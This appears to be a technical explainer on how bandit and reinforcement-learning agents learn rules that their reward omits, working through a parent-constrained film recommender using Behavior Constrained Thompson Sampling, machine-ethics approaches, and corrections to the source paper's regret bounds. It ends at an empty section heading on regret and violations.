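# Learning Behavioural Constraints from Observation in Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning

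## Rules that the reward does not contain

An online learning system keeps learning while it is in use, choosing actions and adjusting its later choices according to the numerical reward it receives. Laws, professional codes, family rules or ethical principles may forbid some of those actions, but the reward often doesn't reflect this. If nobody can write the rules down, the system has to infer them from examples or from the behaviour of people who follow them, and then weigh them against the reward.

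A film recommender for a child counts a high rating as reward, and the child would rate a certain violent film very highly. The parent forbids such films but does not define "too violent". Instead, while setting up the account, the parent marks which of a number of titles the child may watch. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, use this example to introduce behavioural constraints, which are limits on which actions are acceptable in a situation, set independently of the reward. Collecting more ratings will not reveal such a limit, and in this example the ratings would favour a film the parent forbids. In their other example, a doctor may want a diagnosis support system to avoid recommending a drug that typically works, out of concern for the patient's quality of life.

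### The contextual bandit

The recommender faces a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler plays a machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown rate, and can learn the rates only by pulling the arms. Here, each arm is a film. The context is a list of numbers describing the situation before the choice, such as the viewer's age and a summary of past ratings. In every round the agent (the learning program) receives a context, picks one arm and observes that arm's reward, but never finds out how the child would have rated the films it did not offer.

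At round $t$, the agent receives a context $c(t)$ of $d$ numbers, picks an arm $k$, and gets a reward $r_k(t)$ between 0 and 1. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the context, $\mu_k^\top c(t)$, where $\mu_k$ is an unknown list of weights for arm $k$. The agent therefore has to estimate, for each film, how much each feature of the situation raises or lowers the expected rating.

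Since only the chosen arm yields information, the agent has to divide its rounds between exploitation (playing arms that have done well) and exploration (trying arms it has little data on). Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three arms, where each play either succeeds or fails. The agent has played arm A a thousand times with 600 successes, arm B a thousand times with 400, and arm C five times with two. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the best estimate so far, will probably play A forever, even though C has hardly been tried and may be better. If the agent instead chose at random in a fixed share of rounds, it would try C, but it would try B just as often in those rounds, even though B is almost certainly worse than A.

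Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids that waste. For each arm, the agent keeps a range of plausible success rates, which narrows as it tries the arm more. Each round, it draws one rate at random from each range, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's range based on the result. In the example, it would play A about 82% of the time, C about 18%, and B almost never. These percentages are also the probabilities, given the evidence so far, that each arm is the best one. In a contextual bandit, the agent draws a set of weights for each arm instead of a single rate.

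The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost by comparison with a stated best policy (a policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation). If $k^*(t)$ is the arm which that best policy would play at round $t$, and $k(t)$ the arm the agent did play, then regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_{k^*(t)}(t)-r_{k(t)}(t)\bigr).$$

When an agent must obey constraints, its regret depends heavily on the policy it is compared with. Suppose the violent film would bring a reward of 0.9 and the best permitted film 0.6. An agent that offers the permitted film on each of 100 evenings has a regret of 30 against a policy that maximises ratings alone, and a regret of zero against the best policy that follows the parent's rule. Low regret against the ratings-only policy may mean that the agent often broke the rule, so Balakrishnan and colleagues also track the number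 of violations, $E(T)$.

Exploration makes an agent more likely to break a rule it cannot observe. The agent eventually recommends the violent film because it is uncertain how the film will be rated, gets a high rating, and recommends it more often. Nothing in the feedback corrects this, since the parent is not there to object to each recommendation. In the problem Balakrishnan and colleagues study, the parent answers questions only during a training phase. Their method, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, learns first from the parent's answers and then from the ratings. Earlier researchers had also put limits such as budgets on bandits, but the designer set those limits in advance.

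### When actions have later effects

A recommender that offers one film an evening can treat each evening as a separate problem, but when a car changes lanes, each movement changes the position from which it must make the next. The standard model for problems like the car's is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The best policy maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) gives less weight to later rewards. An agent may therefore accept a low reward now to reach a state that leads to higher rewards later.

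Constraints are harder to state and to obey in a Markov decision process than in a bandit. In a bandit, a rule can apply only to a pairing of context and arm, such as a viewer and a film. In a Markov decision process, it may apply to a state, an action in a state, or a whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions from start to finish). A harmless action can also lead to a state from which every continuation breaks a rule, so obeying the rules requires looking ahead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses merging onto a motorway as an example. A small gap between cars is acceptable in good weather with slow, dense traffic, but not in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic. Experienced drivers adjust to this but, like the parent, cannot write the rule as a formula.

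Reinforcement learning learns a policy from reward, and bandits are its simplest case. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. This can have advantages over copying the recorded actions directly. As Liu and colleagues explain, one wrong move takes a copied policy off the recorded path, where it has no examples to follow, and the errors accumulate. A copied policy is also hard to transfer to an environment that works differently, whereas an inferred reward function can, in principle, be reused there. However, many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. A driver who avoids a road, for example, may dislike it or may have no right to use it. Researchers who want to learn the constraints therefore usually assume that the task reward is already known, and infer only the prohibitions that would explain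 the rest of the behaviour.

### Constraints and low rewards

Treating a forbidden action as one with a very bad reward works only as long as nothing else changes. Liu and colleagues show where it stops working with a small example in which two routes lead to a goal. The short route passes through a particular place and earns 10, the long one avoids that place and earns 9, and the expert always takes the long one. The place may be off limits, or passing through it may carry a penalty of a little more than 1 point, say 1.5. Either hypothesis reproduces the expert's choice, since the penalty would reduce the short route's value to 8.5, below the long route's 9.

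Suppose the long route earns only 8 in a new environment. An agent that learned the constraint still takes it, but an agent that learned the penalty goes straight through the place, because that earns 8.5 after the penalty. A much larger penalty would have prevented this, but the expert's behaviour does not show how large it should be, because any penalty above 1 fits equally well. Constraints are not always the right thing to learn, however. If the place were merely unpleasant, the agent that learned the penalty would be right to go through it.

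Philosophers make a similar distinction, which Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, between evaluative categories, such as good and bad, and deontic ones, such as right and wrong. Good and bad come in degrees and depend on the alternatives, but on the standard account right and wrong do neither. Reward resembles the evaluative categories, because an action with a low reward becomes the best choice if every alternative has a lower one. A parent's ban on a film, by contrast, is meant to hold however dull the permitted films are. Knoks and Slavkovik warn that their account is simplified and that specialists dispute a good deal of it, but the two-route example relies on exactly this dependence on alternatives.

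A hard constraint may never be broken, while breaking a soft constraint carries a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, connect this distinction to an older one in ethics between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which bind a person unless something more important overrides them. A ban on horror films might be a hard constraint and a preference for short films on school nights is probably a soft one, but a parent may not have decided which is which until a case comes up.

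In Markov decision processes researchers often express both kinds through a cost $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a ceiling $\varepsilon$ on its expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le \varepsilon .$$

Liu and colleagues call the constraint hard when the ceiling equals the lowest cost that any trajectory could have, which is normally zero. When the ceiling is zero, every trajectory must have zero cost. With a higher ceiling the constraint is soft, because some trajectories may exceed it as long as the average stays below. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) recovers soft constraints, which the expert satisfies on average across episodes.

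Optimisation theory connects a soft constraint in this sense to a penalty. The best policy under a cost ceiling also maximises reward minus weighted cost, $r(s,a)-p\,c(s,a)$, provided the weight $p$ has the right value. That value depends on the environment's rewards and dynamics. Liu and colleagues discuss a shortcut that runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and keeps the combined quantity as a new reward. This makes training more stable, but the learned reward keeps the same $p$ when the agent moves to another environment, where that value may be wrong, as in the two-route example.

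### What "observation" can mean

Researchers use learning constraints "by observation" to refer to different kinds of evidence. In the film recommender, the agent proposes a film in a given context and observes whether a teacher, who may be a person or another program, allows it. This is the most direct evidence available, because it covers bad choices as well as good ones and concerns only permission. But the answer doesn't include a reason. If the parent rejects a film that is both violent and frightening, the agent needs more examples to tell which feature mattered. A no also doesn't distinguish a film the parent mildly disapproves of from one the child must never see. Somebody also has to answer the questions, and the agent has to guess about cases that nobody asks about.

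Demonstrations require less of the person. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions by someone the researchers assume respects the constraints, such as a careful driver. The record contains no forbidden actions, so the agent has to infer them from what the person never did. But a driver may stay off a road because it is closed or because it leads nowhere useful. Liu and colleagues point out that forbidding everything the expert never did is a trivial solution, which fits the data perfectly but is useless as a rule. Detours that gave up reward are better evidence of a constraint. Recognising them requires knowing what the expert was trying to achieve, which is why the assumption of a known task reward matters so much.

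Records of common conduct are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest, because they show what people usually do and no one has checked that those people behave well. A program that treats usual behaviour as permitted will accept widespread speeding and may reject a rare act of kindness. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) similarly distinguishes work that aims at well-defined ethical principles from work that follows socially observed behaviour. Even people's stated opinions, which are closer to moral judgements than their habits are, make an uncertain standard. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, note that moral views vary across cultures, that Americans divide roughly evenly on some questions, and that people in much of the world once broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. The objection has less force for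 everyday matters. Most people queue at a pharmacy, and a robot that learned to queue by watching them would behave roughly as it should.

### Written rules and learned rules

Machine ethics studies how machines should behave towards people and each other. Allen, Smit and Wallach introduced the field's standard terms for the choice between stating rules and learning them in *Artificial morality* (2005). A top-down system applies a theory or code that people have written in advance to each decision. A bottom-up system learns acceptable behaviour from data or experience. Hybrid systems combine the two. Balakrishnan and colleagues classify their recommender as bottom-up because the agent receives examples of right and wrong choices but never the rule behind them.

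The main argument for writing the rules first is predictability. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a system following predetermined guidelines behaves predictably and uses knowledge that people already have. Such a system is also easier to check. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that engineers have long experience in verifying symbolic programs, while guarantees about a purely learned system are probabilistic and rest on strong assumptions. Applying general principles to particular cases is difficult, however, because human knowledge is seldom as detailed as a program needs, and some of it may be lost when it is translated into rules. Allen and colleagues add that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none, and that some would require computing consequences without limit. The law is more definite, but Tolmeijer and colleagues point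 out that it leaves most everyday questions open, such as when a machine may lie, since lying is legal in most contexts but nobody would accept a machine that lied all the time.

Learning from examples avoids the translation problem, which is its main attraction for the parent with no rule to offer. It also scales. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites Delphi, a language model that learned from 1.7 million annotations of human moral judgement and predicted such judgements more accurately than standard language models did. But the labels have to be consistent, and the system may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training data. Allen and colleagues are also doubtful because bringing up children is a bottom-up method too, and its results are not reliable. Knoks and Slavkovik say that agents trained on human feedback can justify a decision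 only by reporting that it maximised the reward.

Some hybrid systems try to combine the advantages of hand-written rules and learning from examples. In GenEth, a system for ethical dilemmas in medicine, experts judge cases and the program derives explicit rules from their judgements. Engineers can then inspect and verify the rules with existing tools.

The balance between these approaches has shifted with the technology. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 48 ethical machines in 2020 and found that most were top-down and a little under a quarter were hybrids. They listed only two as using reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the machine ethics work that uses reinforcement learning and was published before January 2024. They found that this work had grown steadily since 2020, was mostly bottom-up and sometimes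 hybrid, and seldom followed a particular moral theory. Their search returned 605 results. They give the number of papers selected as 62 in one passage and 48 in another, and some papers fall into several groups, so the counts below, taken from their lists, are approximate.

| Basis of classification | Papers in each group |
|---|---|
| Part of the learning system changed | reward function 22; policy 8; value function 3; objective function 2; other 4 |
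| Type of reinforcement learning | standard 14; multi-objective 13; inverse 7; constrained or safe 3; partially observable 2; other 5 |
| Ethical basis | human expert values 13; duties and rules 12; consequences 11; virtues 4; unspecified 5 |

Most of this work puts the ethics into the reward. In multi-objective learning, for instance, the designer typically adds an ethical reward alongside the task reward, and the agent trades one off against the other. Vishwanath and colleagues classify such systems as bottom-up mainly because they are not based on a moral theory, but a designer who writes an ethical reward by hand still decides in advance what counts as good. Much less work infers the rules from what people do or approve of. Inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods closest to this approach, accounts for 7 of the 42 papers that the reviewers sorted by type.

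The film recommender shows how loose the categories are. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) first presented it as an interactive demonstration, which the reviewers file under constrained or safe learning. They file the fuller paper on the same idea under standard methods, the category that includes bandits. They also classify systems by whose ethics they follow, and place a later version of the recommender among those whose designers or researchers decide. In the story, the parent decides, but in the fuller paper's film experiment the researchers had no parents to consult and made up the rules about age and genre themselves.

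Vishwanath and colleagues warn more generally of "anecdotal ethics", in which methods are shaped by their developers' own moral sensitivities. They also complain that few teams share test problems, so researchers usually compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics. They add that some supposedly ethical tasks, such as a robot learning to cook what its owner likes, are really about taste. A parent's list of approved films may also be a matter of taste. The learning problem is the same whether a limit comes from a moral principle or a household's habits, because the agent has to respect a limit that its reward does not include.

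## An agent taught by yes-or-no answers

Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, which Balakrishnan and colleagues designed for the film recommender, runs in two phases. In each of the $N$ rounds of the teaching phase, the agent sees a context and picks an arm, and a teacher tells it whether that arm is allowed in that context. Rewards play no part in this phase. In each of the $T$ rounds of the recommendation phase, the agent sees a context, picks an arm and observes only the reward, so it gets no further information about the rules.

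The notation needs one repair. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the teacher's answer in one sentence as feedback on whether a choice is allowed, and a few lines later as a measure of violation that the agent should minimise. The agent's choice rule favours arms with a high value, so if 1 stood for a violation the agent would seek violations out. In what follows, $p_k(t)=1$ means that arm $k$ is allowed at round $t$ and $p_k(t)=0$ that it is forbidden, which is also how the researchers code their film experiment. The number of violations is then

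$$E(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-p_{k(t)}(t)\bigr).$$

In the teaching phase, the agent can choose its questions by Thompson sampling, counting each yes as a reward of 1, or it can choose them at random. Thompson sampling favours arms that the agent expects the teacher to allow, so it hears fewer refusals over time. But a refusal during teaching does no harm beyond taking a moment of the teacher's time, so avoiding refusals has little benefit, and the agent may end up knowing little about the forbidden arms. Random questions cover all the arms evenly, and in the film experiment they led to fewer violations later at every reward weight up to 0.5.

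### Two beliefs about every arm

For each arm the agent holds one belief about reward and another about permission. Both have the same form. The agent assumes that permission, like reward, is a weighted sum of the context, and for each it keeps a best guess at the weights together with a measure of its uncertainty. For the reward of arm $k$ these are

$$B_k=I+\sum_{\tau:\,k(\tau)=k}c(\tau)c(\tau)^\top,\qquad \hat\mu_k=B_k^{-1}\sum_{\tau:\,k(\tau)=k}r_k(\tau)\,c(\tau),$$

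where $I$ is the identity matrix and the sums run over the rounds in which the agent played arm $k$. The matrix $B_k$ grows as the agent tries the arm in more contexts. The list $\hat\mu_k$ is the least-squares fit to the rewards so far, pulled slightly towards zero. The agent's belief about the true weights is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and covariance $v^2B_k^{-1}$, so it narrows as $B_k$ grows. The belief about permission has its own matrix $\hat B_k$ and best guess $\hat\mu^e_k$, which the agent calculates in the same way from the teacher's answers.

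The method comes from *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012), where the agent updates only the arm it has just played. Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula instead adds up the contexts of all rounds for every arm. This is presumably a slip, because the agent would then become confident about films it had never offered.

The constant $v$ sets how widely the agent's draws scatter:

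$$v=R\sqrt{\tfrac{24}{z}\,d\,\ln\tfrac{1}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $R$ measures the noise in the rewards, $z$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ (no longer the discount factor) is the probability that the guarantee on regret fails. Agrawal and Goyal use the Gaussian only to generate draws, and their guarantee holds for any rewards within fixed limits, so it matters little that film ratings and yes-or-no answers are not Gaussian.

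In each recommendation round the agent draws a list of reward weights $\tilde\mu_k(t)$ and a list of permission weights $\tilde\mu^e_k(t)$ for every arm, and plays

$$k(t)=\arg\max_k\;\Bigl[\sigma\,\tilde\mu_k(t)^\top c(t)+(1-\sigma)\,\tilde\mu^e_k(t)^\top c(t)\Bigr].$$

The reward weight $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a person sets in advance. At 0 the agent follows only what it learned from the teacher, and at 1 it follows only the rewards. After playing an arm, the agent updates its reward belief for that arm only. Its permission beliefs stay as they were at the end of teaching.

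### One evening's choice

Suppose the same child watches every evening, so the context is always the single number 1. The matrices then reduce to counts. After $n$ observations that add up to $S$, the best guess is $S/(n+1)$ and the standard deviation is $v/\sqrt{n+1}$. Let $v$ be 0.3. The agent can offer a violent thriller, which the child would rate 0.9, or a comedy, which the child would rate 0.6. The parent forbids the thriller.

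During teaching, the parent answers nine questions about each film, always no for the thriller and always yes for the comedy. The agent's best guesses for permission are therefore 0/10 and 9/10. Suppose the agent also has ratings from before the parent set any rules, three of 0.9 for the thriller and fifteen of 0.6 for the comedy. Its best guesses for reward are 2.7/4 and 9/16.

| | Thriller (forbidden) | Comedy (allowed) |
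|---|---|---|
| Reward: best guess (standard deviation) | 0.675 (0.150) | 0.563 (0.075) |
| Permission: best guess (standard deviation) | 0.000 (0.095) | 0.900 (0.095) |
| Tonight's reward draw | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tonight's permission draw | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Score with $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.238 | 0.828 |
| Score with $\sigma=0.9$ | 0.725 | 0.587 |

With a reward weight of 0.25, the agent offers the comedy. If the child rates it 0.6 again, the best guess for its reward moves to 9.6/17, or 0.565, the standard deviation falls to 0.073, and nothing else changes. With a weight of 0.9, the agent offers the thriller, and a rating of 0.9 raises the best guess for that film's reward from 0.675 to 0.72.

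### When a weighted sum protects a rule

The protection that the sum offers is easiest to see without any uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows every reward exactly, knows that each permission value is exactly 0 or 1, and has at least one allowed arm. A forbidden arm with reward $r_f$ scores $\sigma r_f$, and an allowed arm with reward $r_a$ scores $\sigma r_a+(1-\sigma)$. The forbidden arm scores higher only if

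$$\sigma(r_f-r_a)>1-\sigma,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \sigma>\frac{1}{1+\Delta},\quad \Delta=r_f-r_a.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\Delta$ is at most 1 and the right-hand side is at least 0.5. A forbidden arm can therefore win only if the reward weight is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it can at most tie, and only when its reward is 1 and the best allowed arm's reward is 0. When the gap is smaller, the rule holds up to a higher weight. For the thriller and the comedy, the gap is 0.3 and the rule holds up to a weight of 0.77. With a gap of 0.1, it holds up to 0.91.

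Under these conditions, every weight between 0 and 0.5 leads to the same choices. Every allowed arm receives the same bonus of $1-\sigma$, so the agent takes the allowed arm with the highest reward. A constraint mask, a comparison agent that receives the true rules and removes the forbidden arms before choosing, picks the same arm. At a weight of exactly 0, the agent still obeys the rule but ignores ratings when choosing among the allowed films.

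If every arm is forbidden, no arm gets the bonus and the agent plays the forbidden arm with the highest reward. A mask would leave no arm to play, so its designer has to provide a fallback, such as offering no film. The weighted sum needs the same fallback, but its designer may not notice that it is missing because the program runs without an error.

VentureBeat's *IBM researchers train AI to follow code of ethics*, a report on the film demonstration, describes a slider with which parents balance the ethical principles against the child's preferences. If the permission values are exact, moving the slider within the range below 0.5 changes nothing, though a parent would reasonably expect every movement to have some effect. Above 0.5, the effect depends on ratings that the parent doesn't know. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same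 difficulty with weighted sums in general, because users must know the rewards beforehand to find a weight that produces the outcome they want. It also grants that when such a weight is easy to find, a weighted sum has the advantage of working with any ordinary method for learning from a single reward.

The slider also depends on one person setting the weight and another supplying the ratings. Nicholas Mattei, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that people who set limits for themselves can also override them.

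A hard constraint has lexicographic priority over reward, meaning that reward only breaks ties between options that rank equally on the constraint, as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that one combined score can reproduce such an ordering when all the quantities are whole numbers, but that no score can when they vary continuously. The film case works because permission changes by a whole unit while reward varies by at most one. If permission could take any value between 0 and 1, an arm with a permission advantage of $g$ would lose to any rival whose reward was more than $g(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ higher, so for any positive weight $\sigma$, a small enough advantage could lose. For Markov decision processes, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition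 under which no single reward can express a strict priority, and replaces the reward with a list of utilities that the agent compares in order.

### How errors weaken the protection

The agent has only estimates of the permission values, and unlike the exact values, these vary continuously. If the estimated permission of the allowed arm exceeds that of the forbidden arm by $g$, the agent chooses the forbidden arm when $\sigma>g/(g+\Delta)$. If no estimate is wrong by more than $e$, $g$ can be as small as $1-2e$, so the largest weight that is safe for every possible pair of rewards also falls.

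| Largest error in a permission estimate | Smallest gap between allowed and forbidden | Reward weight must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

More teaching reduces the error that comes from having few answers, but it does not help if a weighted sum of the context cannot match the rule. Suppose the parent allows the thriller only when no younger sibling is in the room and it isn't a school night. The context consists of a constant 1, a number that is 1 if a younger sibling is in the room and 0 if not, and another that is 1 on a school night and 0 otherwise. If the teacher answers equally often about all four combinations, then even with unlimited answers the best linear fit gives the thriller a permission of 0.75 when neither condition applies, 0.25 when one does, and −0.25 when both do. The correct values are 1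 when neither applies and 0 otherwise.

These errors can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the comedy is allowed every evening, so its estimated permission is 1. On a free evening without the sibling, both films are allowed, but the comedy's estimated permission is 0.25 higher than the thriller's. With a reward weight of 0.25, the agent offers the thriller only if the child would rate it more than 0.75 higher than the comedy. With a weight of 0.4, a difference of 0.375 is enough, and the agent still follows the rule on school nights because the weight is below the safe limit of 0.43. Once the estimates contain errors, the choice of weight below 0.5 matters, because a low weight magnifies the errors about permission and a high one makes the reward more likely to override the rule.

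Uncertainty about reward also causes violations. The limit of 0.5 relies on rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent compares random draws, which can fall outside that range. With $R=1$, $z=0.5$, $d=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the formula for $v$ gives about 12. Suppose the agent's estimates of both permission values and of the comedy's reward, 0.6, are exact, but it has never offered the thriller. With a reward weight of 0.25, it chooses the thriller whenever the thriller's reward draw exceeds 3.6, which at first happens in about 38% of rounds, even though it has learned the rule exactly. The designer can prevent this by cutting the reward draws off at 0 and 1, or reduce it by using a much smaller $v$.

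Violations from this cause become rarer as the agent learns the ratings, but those caused by uncertainty about permission do not, because the agent makes new permission draws in every round from beliefs that stopped narrowing when the teaching ended. With $v=0.3$ and one answer from the parent about each film, the best guesses for permission are 0 for the thriller and 0.5 for the comedy, each with a standard deviation of 0.21. Once the agent knows both ratings, a weight of 0.25 leads it to offer the thriller on about 9% of evenings for as long as the system runs. Nine questions about each film reduce the chance to about one in a billion per evening. A few questions are enough in an example this simple, but a real system has to spread its questions over many arms and contexts.

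### Removing arms instead of adding scores

When the designer knows the rules, a mask is simpler than a weighted sum. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter who uses Thompson sampling to learn the fastest route to work and is told each morning which roads are closed. The only change to the method is to pick the best draw among the open routes.

An agent that has to learn the rules can also use a mask, by removing every arm whose permission draw falls below a cut-off. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) proposes such a method. In each round, the agent draws a model that predicts the reward and a safety measure for every action. It then chooses among the actions whose predicted safety reaches a set share of what an existing baseline policy would achieve. Unlike the film recommender, this agent observes the safety measure after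 every action and so continues to learn about it.

A mask with a cut-off at 0.5 would get the parent's rule about siblings and school nights right on all four kinds of evening, because the fitted values, though inaccurate, all fall on the correct side of the cut-off. It also ignores differences between allowed films, so the comedy loses its undeserved advantage. With less clear-cut estimates, either method can do better. If the thriller and the comedy, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, have estimated permissions of 0.4 and 0.55, the mask removes the thriller, while a weighted sum with $\sigma=0.4$ picks it by 0.60 to 0.57. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.9, the mask allows both films and the thriller wins on reward. A weighted sum with $\sigma=0.25$ picks the comedy by 0.83 to 0.68, because it still counts the agent's greater confidence that the comedy is allowed.

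If the agent ranked the arms by estimated permission and used reward only to break ties, reward would almost never matter, because two estimates are almost never equal. The agent would always offer a film with a permission of 0.91 over one with 0.90, whatever their ratings. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) identifies the underlying problem, which is that an agent that knows only estimates can never be certain that two arms are equally good on the more important objective. The paper makes progress by assuming that the learner knows the best arm's value in advance. This assumption is harmless for permission, since an allowed arm has the value 1 by definition, and a cut-off somewhat below 1 is a natural way to use it.

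### Regret against ratings alone

Balakrishnan and colleagues state two upper bounds on their agent's regret, both of which build on the work of Agrawal and Goyal. For a problem in which all arms share one list of weights, Agrawal and Goyal prove that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{z}\sqrt{T^{1+z}}\;\ln(Td)\,\ln\frac1\gamma .$$

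Since $z$ is less than 1, this grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the film recommender each arm has its own list of weights. For that case they prove a separate bound, of the order of $d\sqrt{K T^{1+z}\ln K/z}\,\ln T\,\ln(1/\gamma)$, which increases with the number of arms $K$ because each arm adds more weights to learn.

Balakrishnan and colleagues quote the earlier result in a different form,

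$$G(T)=\frac{d\gamma}{z}\sqrt{T^{z+1}}\,(\ln(T)\,d)\,\ln\frac1\gamma ,$$

and the version in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, which omits the proofs, prints the same expression. It does not depend on the number of arms, although it should. The factor $\gamma$ in front must also be a mistake. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, so does $\gamma\ln(1/\gamma)$, and the formula would then promise almost no regret with near certainty, even for an agent that has yet to learn anything. The growth with $T$ is correct, however, and the remaining problems with the theorems do not depend on these slips.

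Theorem 1 compares the agent with the policy that maximises reward and ignores the rules:

$$R(T)\le \sigma\,G(T)+(1-\sigma)\,c_{\max}\,T\,\bigl\|\tilde\mu^*_{\max}+\mu^e_{\min}\bigr\|_2 .$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the length of the longest context and $\tilde\mu^*_{\max}$ is the size of the largest list of true reward weights. The theorem defines a corresponding $\mu^e_{\max}$ for permission but never defines the $\mu^e_{\min}$ in its formula, and the proof ends with $\mu^e_{\max}$ instead.

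The part proportional to $T$ reflects the reward lost by following a rule that conflicts with the reward, such as the parent's rule, which lowers the reward by 0.3 every evening. Learning cannot remove this loss, because it comes from the rule rather than from ignorance. A bound without a linear term would be false for any agent that obeys a reward-lowering rule in a fixed share of rounds.

An example with two extreme arms shows which version of the formula can be right. The only context is the number 1. Arm A earns 1 and is forbidden, and arm B earns 0 and is allowed. An agent that knows these values and has a reward weight of 0.25 always plays B, so it earns 1 less per round than the policy that always plays A. With $\mu^e_{\max}=1$, the linear term allows a loss of $0.75\times(1+1)=1.5$ per round, which covers this loss. If $\mu^e_{\min}$ means the smallest list of permission weights,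 which here is 0, the term allows only 0.75 per round, and the agent's regret exceeds the bound once $T$ is large.

Balakrishnan and colleagues comment that their bound reduces to the one for ordinary Thompson sampling when the constrained policy is close to the best reward policy. An earlier line of the proof would support this, because it contains the difference between the reward weights and the permission weights. The final formula replaces this difference with the sum of their sizes. This is valid because the sum is at least as large as the difference, but the sum does not shrink to zero when the two lists of weights agree. Even the difference would be a poor measure of how much reward the agent loses by following a rule. If the parent allows every film, all the permission weights are 1 and may be far from the reward weights, yet the agent loses no reward.

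### Regret against a weighted benchmark

Theorem 2 uses a more forgiving comparison. Its benchmark knows the true rewards and the true permissions, and maximises $\sigma^*$ times reward plus $1-\sigma^*$ times permission, where $\sigma^*$ is an "optimal" weight that the paper doesn't explain further. The stated bound is

$$R(T)\le \max(\sigma^*,\sigma)\,G(T)+\max(1-\sigma^*,\,1-\sigma)\,G(N),$$

from which Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that regret grows more slowly than both $T$ and $N$.

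The two extreme arms are a counterexample. With $\sigma=0.25$, the agent scores A at 0.25 and B at 0.75, and always plays B. A benchmark with $\sigma^*=0.75$ scores A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, and always plays A. The agent earns 1 less reward than the benchmark in every round, so its regret is exactly $T$. If regret also counts permission, using the benchmark's weights, the agent loses 0.5 per round and its regret is still linear.

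The error first appears at the start of the proof, which subtracts the agent's score, calculated with $\sigma$, from the benchmark's score, calculated with $\sigma^*$. In the example this gives $0.75-0.75=0$ in every round, although the two policies never choose the same arm. The next step bounds the difference by the errors in the estimated rewards and permissions, but leaves out the term $(\sigma^*-\sigma)(\tilde\mu^*_k-\tilde\mu^{e*}_k)^\top c(t)$, which for arm A is 0.5 even when every estimate is perfect.

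The theorem must therefore assume that $\sigma=\sigma^*$, or at least that both weights lead to the same choice in every context. If permission is exact and some arm is always allowed, any two weights between 0 and 0.5 meet this condition.

Even with equal weights, the term $G(N)$ measures the wrong thing. It bounds the permission the agent loses through poor choices during the $N$ teaching rounds, but the errors that remain after teaching affect all $T$ rounds of use. If we ignore constants and logarithms and take $z$ close to 0, the total loss during teaching is about $\sqrt N$, or $1/\sqrt N$ per round. If the agent keeps losing at that average rate in use, it loses about $T/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 teaching rounds and 50,000 rounds of use, this is 500, whereas the theorem's $G(N)$ is 100. More teaching should also reduce the loss in use, and it does lower $T/\sqrt N$, but it raises $G(N)$.

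The estimate $T/\sqrt N$ also assumes that the contexts the agent meets in use resemble those it was taught on. Agrawal and Goyal don't need this assumption and even let an adversary choose the contexts, but their agent receives feedback in every round and can correct itself. An agent that learned a parent's rules from questions about weekend viewing gets no such feedback when it applies them on school nights, so it can't correct its mistakes.

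The bound on reward learning does not automatically carry over either. Agrawal and Goyal's proof relies on the agent playing the arm with the highest reward draw, but the constrained agent often plays a different one. If the agent knew the permission values exactly, this would probably matter little, since they would only add a fixed number to each arm's score. But the score also includes random permission draws, so the bound would need a new proof.

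### Regret and violations

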